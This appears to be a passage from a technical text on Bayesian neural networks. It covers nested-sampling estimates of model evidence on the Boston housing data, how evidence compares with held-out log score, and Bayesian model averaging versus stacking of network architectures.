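The Gaussian approximation is doubtful for neural networks, so testing the evidence itself requires a more accurate calculation. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (Javid, Handley and colleagues, 2020) used nested sampling. The algorithm starts with 1,000 weight settings drawn from the prior. It repeatedly discards the one with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new draw from the prior that has a higher likelihood. Each step removes about a thousandth of the remaining prior probability. The sum of the discarded likelihoods, each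 multiplied by the prior probability removed at that step, gives the evidence.

They compared 49 models with zero to four hidden layers, at most 8 units per layer, and 14 to 156 parameters. The data were 506 Boston house-price records with 13 inputs, split in half at random ten times. Some models fixed the noise and all the prior scales at 1, while in others the sampler also inferred them. The table gives results for tanh networks, where the models that infer the scales have separate ones for the weights and biases of each layer.

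| Units in each hidden layer | Test error, fixed scales | Log evidence, fixed | Test error, learned scales | Log evidence, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0.342 | −294.2 | 0.342 | −202.1 |
| 2 | 0.275 | −286.8 | 0.209 | −141.4 |
| 4 | 0.271 | −287.6 | 0.198 | −121.9 |
| 2, 2 | 0.277 | −289.0 | 0.204 | −131.0 |
| 4, 4 | 0.272 | −289.2 | 0.179 | −115.4 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.273 | −289.9 | 0.180 | −116.3 |

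With fixed scales, the evidence did not predict test error across network sizes. Among ReLU networks, the one with 2 units had about 24 times the evidence of the one with two layers of 4 units, but its test error was higher, at 0.253 against 0.231. With learned scales, higher evidence generally went with lower test error. MacKay had found the same contrast between one shared decay rate and separate ones.

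The linear model shows that squared error is an incomplete test because it ignores the width of the error bars. Learning the scales left the model's test error at 0.342 but raised its log evidence by 92. Most of that gain must come from the noise level, since a noise variance of 1 is as large as the variance of the standardised outputs. Javid and colleagues give the preferred noise standard deviation as 3.4, but on such outputs this makes sense only as the reciprocal of the standard deviation, which would then be about 0.29. The fixed-scale networks typically missed by about 0.5, the square root of their test error, so observation intervals based on a noise standard deviation of 1 would have been about twice as wide as they should be.

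The study covers one small data set and networks far narrower than those that approach a GP, so it is weak evidence about larger networks. It also did not measure coverage or held-out log scores. Runs took up to 12 hours on a 16-core processor, so the method is impractical for most networks in use.

### Evidence or held-out score

The evidence is itself a sum of log scores. By the chain rule of probability,

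log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The early terms score predictions made from almost no data, so they depend heavily on the prior. The held-out log score measures only predictions made after training on the full set.

The evidence and the held-out log score can disagree even in a model with one parameter. Suppose 100 observations, each a constant plus noise of variance 1, average 0.5. A zero-mean Gaussian prior on the constant with variance 1 has about nine times the evidence of one with variance 100. Yet both priors give a posterior standard deviation of 0.10 and posterior means within 0.005 of each other, so their predictions for the next observation are practically the same. The held-out log score is more relevant for choosing an architecture to predict with. The evidence is useful when data are too scarce to set any aside, or when there are many variances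 to tune, provided the prior scales are learned.

### Averaging over architectures

One can also average the predictions of several architectures. Bayesian model averaging weights each one by its posterior probability. Lee's *Model Selection and Model Averaging for Neural Networks*, from the 1990s, developed this for the number of hidden units and the choice of inputs, and Thodberg's *Bayesian Backprop in Action* (1993) built committees from the networks with the highest evidence. Javid and colleagues' best average, over all the models with layer-by-layer scales, had a test error of 0.173, compared with 0.179 for the best single network. The gain is smaller than the standard error of the single network's result, about 0.008, but averaging did not require knowing in advance which network would do best.

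Weighting models by their evidence often puts almost all the weight on one model, as it did for some of Fisher and Marzouk's candidate features. That is appropriate if one of the models is true, but with most real data none is, and the average then discards alternatives that could have widened the error bars. Stacking instead chooses the weights that maximise the leave-one-out log score of the combined prediction, so a model keeps some weight if it predicts well where the others do badly.

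Sheinkman and Wade compared these approaches on ten MFVI fits of the same 20-unit ReLU network from different starting points. Stacking and a plain average gave similar results outside the training range, and both improved the uncertainty estimates. Weights proportional to the exponential of the total leave-one-out score gave worse predictions and almost no function uncertainty, because they again concentrated on one fit. In a milder test just beyond the edge of the training data, stacking was slightly better than the plain average. Equal weights are a sensible default for a handful of similar networks, and stacking is worth using when some candidates are clearly worse than others.
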